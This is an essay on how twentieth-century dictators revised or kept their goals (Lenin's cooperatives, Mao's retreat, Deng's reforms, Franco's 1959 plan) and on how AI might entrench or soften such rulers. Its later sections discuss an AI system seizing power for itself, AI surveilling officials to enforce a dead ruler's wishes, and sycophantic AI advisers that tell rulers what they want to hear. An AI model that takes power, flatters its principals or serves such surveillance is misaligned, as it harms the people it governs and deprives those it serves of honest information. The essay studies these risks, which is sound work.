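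Some of Lenin's thinking had changed more deeply by January 1923. In *On Cooperation*, he admitted "a radical modification in our whole outlook on socialism" (Lenin, 1923). The party had once ridiculed cooperatives as a route to socialism. Lenin now thought that if the state owned the land and large industry, almost all that remained was to persuade peasants to join cooperatives, which would take at least one or two decades of education.

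Lenin's final goal was still a socialist society under Communist rule, but he had revised his idea of what that society would look like and how much force it would take to build. He first changed his position to adapt to revolt and hunger, and later partly because he had come to believe in the new one.

Strokes forced Lenin out of daily government before he died in January 1924, so nobody knows whether he would have kept to this view. Stalin, his successor, abandoned the policy at the end of the 1920s for a harsher, less flexible programme that drove peasants onto collective farms.

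### Mao's retreat and Deng's reforms

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly by moving peasants into huge communes. Officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took grain that peasants needed to live on. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people.

Mao had begun to correct some excesses early in 1959. But that July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a letter criticising the campaign. Mao treated the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng and punished officials who agreed with him. The campaign intensified and the famine got worse. Mao seems to have been able to change a policy on his own initiative, but not when the change would have looked like a victory for a critic.

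The party began to retreat in late 1960. It made the communes smaller and returned private plots to peasants, and some provinces let families farm on their own. Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping managed much of the recovery, and Mao accepted some blame at a large party conference in January 1962. Later that year, with the worst of the famine over, Mao halted family farming and called for renewed class struggle. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, which removed Liu and Deng from power, and Liu died in custody.

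Mao had therefore adapted without changing his mind, and he reversed part of the retreat once the emergency had passed. He did so both because family farming conflicted with his idea of socialism and because its success had raised the standing of colleagues who might have replaced him.

Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his successor Hua Guofeng had arrested Mao's closest radical allies, including Mao's widow. But Hua's supporters promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided. Deng returned to office in 1977 and outmanoeuvred Hua by using Mao's own slogan, "seek truth from facts", to justify judging policies by their results. By the early 1980s, families were farming for themselves across most of China, and the government was inviting foreign investment.

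Deng had belonged to the party since the 1920s and had defended family farming in 1962. He did not need new evidence to favor reform, but he could not carry it out until Mao died. He then changed some of the party's goals, giving up class struggle as its main task and letting some people grow rich before others. He kept one-party rule, declaring it beyond debate in 1979 and using the army to defend it in 1989.

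The party's beliefs seem to have weakened since then. Althaus and colleagues think most members are careerists and guess that 5–25% are true believers. They cite a 2023 Pew Research Center analysis that found 40% of party members believed in feng shui, a traditional practice hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism.

### Franco's economic turn of 1959

Francisco Franco tried to make Spain economically self-sufficient after winning the civil war in 1939. The state controlled prices and restricted trade. By the late 1950s inflation was high and Spain had almost run out of foreign currency to pay for imports.

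In 1957 Franco brought in new economic ministers, some of them members of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei. They drew up the Stabilisation Plan of July 1959, which cut public spending, devalued the currency and opened Spain to trade and foreign investment. Foreign governments and the International Monetary Fund provided loans. Franco distrusted the plan but accepted it, and the economy grew rapidly during the 1960s.

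Franco gave up economic self-sufficiency but kept his personal rule, the ban on political parties and press censorship. His government was still executing opponents in September 1975, two months before he died. He seems to have sincerely believed in self-sufficiency, but it mattered less to him than staying in power. His regime fits the expectation that a ruler with thin goals will give way on policy but not on his own position.

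Franco also tried to control what would happen after his death. In 1969 he named as his successor Juan Carlos, a prince who had sworn loyalty to the regime's principles, and he told Spaniards that he had left everything tied up, and well tied up. After Franco died, the new king and his ministers legalised parties and held a free election in June 1977. Spain had a democratic constitution by the end of 1978.

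| Case | What gave way | What stayed | How the change happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenin, 1921 | Grain seizures and the ban on private trade | One-party rule and state control of large industry | Adaptation, with some persuasion |
| Mao, 1960–62 | Very large communes and, briefly, the ban on family farming | Collective farming as the goal, and his own supremacy | Adaptation, which he partly reversed |
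| Deng, from 1978 | Communes, class struggle and much central planning | One-party rule | Succession |
| Franco, 1959 | Economic self-sufficiency | Personal dictatorship | Adaptation |

None of these rulers gave up power, and the largest changes in China and Spain came after a ruler's death. The cases probably make rulers look more flexible than they are, because each is famous for a reversal. Hitler never reversed his position on race, and the Khmer Rouge kept to their programme until Vietnam drove them out. A succession doesn't always bring change either. North Korea has had three rulers from the same family since 1948 and is still among the world's most closed dictatorships.

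### How AI could close the routes

Lenin, Mao and Franco all retreated because other people could make their policies fail. Peasants could grow less food, sailors could mutiny, and foreign lenders could refuse to lend. A ruler whose machines grew the food, guarded the streets and produced most of the country's wealth would face less of this pressure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Voting and consumer choice weaken, and so does the less visible influence people have because institutions need them to function.

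AI could also prevent succession. Althaus and colleagues suggest that drastic life extension or whole brain emulation (running a copy of someone's mind on a computer) could let a dictator rule indefinitely. Suppose that rulers last 20 years on average, and that each new one has a one-in-three chance of substantially changing the regime's goals. Over a century with five successions, the chance of at least one substantial change would be about 87%. If the first ruler never died or lost office, the chance of a change through succession would be zero.

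A ruler who died might still leave AI systems to enforce his instructions. Franco had to rely on a prince's oath, which the prince interpreted freely once he became king. Mao purged Deng but later allowed him to return. An AI system that could examine every official's record and private messages might have found the prince and Deng unreliable and kept them from power.

Persuasion would also become harder if a ruler's advisers always agreed with him. Companies train many AI systems partly on the judgements of human raters, who tend to reward answers that match their own views. This makes the systems sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. A ruler could deliberately demand such agreement. Althaus and colleagues mention that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have censored topics in line with party propaganda.

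An adviser who praises a policy whether or not it works gives the ruler no information. The man who was 99.9% sure could change his mind after four warnings, but only if they reached him. Consulting a thousand copies of the same system would not help much either, because they would probably all make the same mistakes.

Even accurate advice might leave a bad goal in place. In the past, dogmatic rulers sometimes had to reconsider because their dogma led to disasters. An AI system that repeated a ruler's doctrine but planned from evidence would spare him those disasters without questioning what he wanted. If machines could make collective farms productive, for example, famine would no longer discredit them, but the people on them would still not be free to leave.

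### How AI could open them

AI could also give rulers advice undistorted by fear, which they have rarely had. In 1958 Chinese officials claimed nearly twice the real harvest, partly because an honest report could end a career. An AI system could measure crops from satellite images without that pressure. It could also deliver bad news in private, so that a ruler could change course without appearing to give in to a rival. Mao's reaction to Peng's letter suggests that this could matter a great deal.

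There is some evidence that AI can change firmly held beliefs. Althaus and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. But the participants had agreed to take part, and probably few had as much to lose by changing their minds as a dictator who has killed for his beliefs. A ruler could also end the conversation or replace the AI.

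Althaus and colleagues suggest that one way to keep a fanatic listening is to tell him that if he is right, more knowledge can only vindicate him. Some fanatics might accept an honest process of learning on those terms. But Althaus and colleagues also warn that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe. An opportunist might be more open to good advice, because he needs accurate information to stay in power, but he has no reason to ask his advisers whether he should rule at all.

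Whether a human ruler would listen to advice also affects how he compares with an AI system that had seized power for itself. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the note rough and is not confident in its conclusions. He expects developers to train AI systems to be kind, and thinks a person who seizes the world is more likely than most to be callous and may be vengeful or sadistic. He also worries that a human would make enormous mistakes, but thinks one who followed AI advice could handle difficult decisions as well as an AI could. On the forum LessWrong, where the note also appeared, one commenter recalled that several people there had considered the question earlier and judged a human takeover probably better in expectation.

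The case for the human ruler depends partly on his ability to change. Davidson points out that most people want familiar things, such as friendship, love and games, and that human values have shifted before as people learned more. An adviser could appeal to those wants even in a ruler with a terrible programme. Davidson thinks the values of an AI system that seized power would be much harder to predict, so it is also harder to know what might persuade it.

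The ruler's advisers would have the most influence if their makers had trained them to be truthful before he took power. Afterwards he could have them retrained, and a fanatic would probably want to. An opportunist might leave them as they were as long as their honesty was useful to him.
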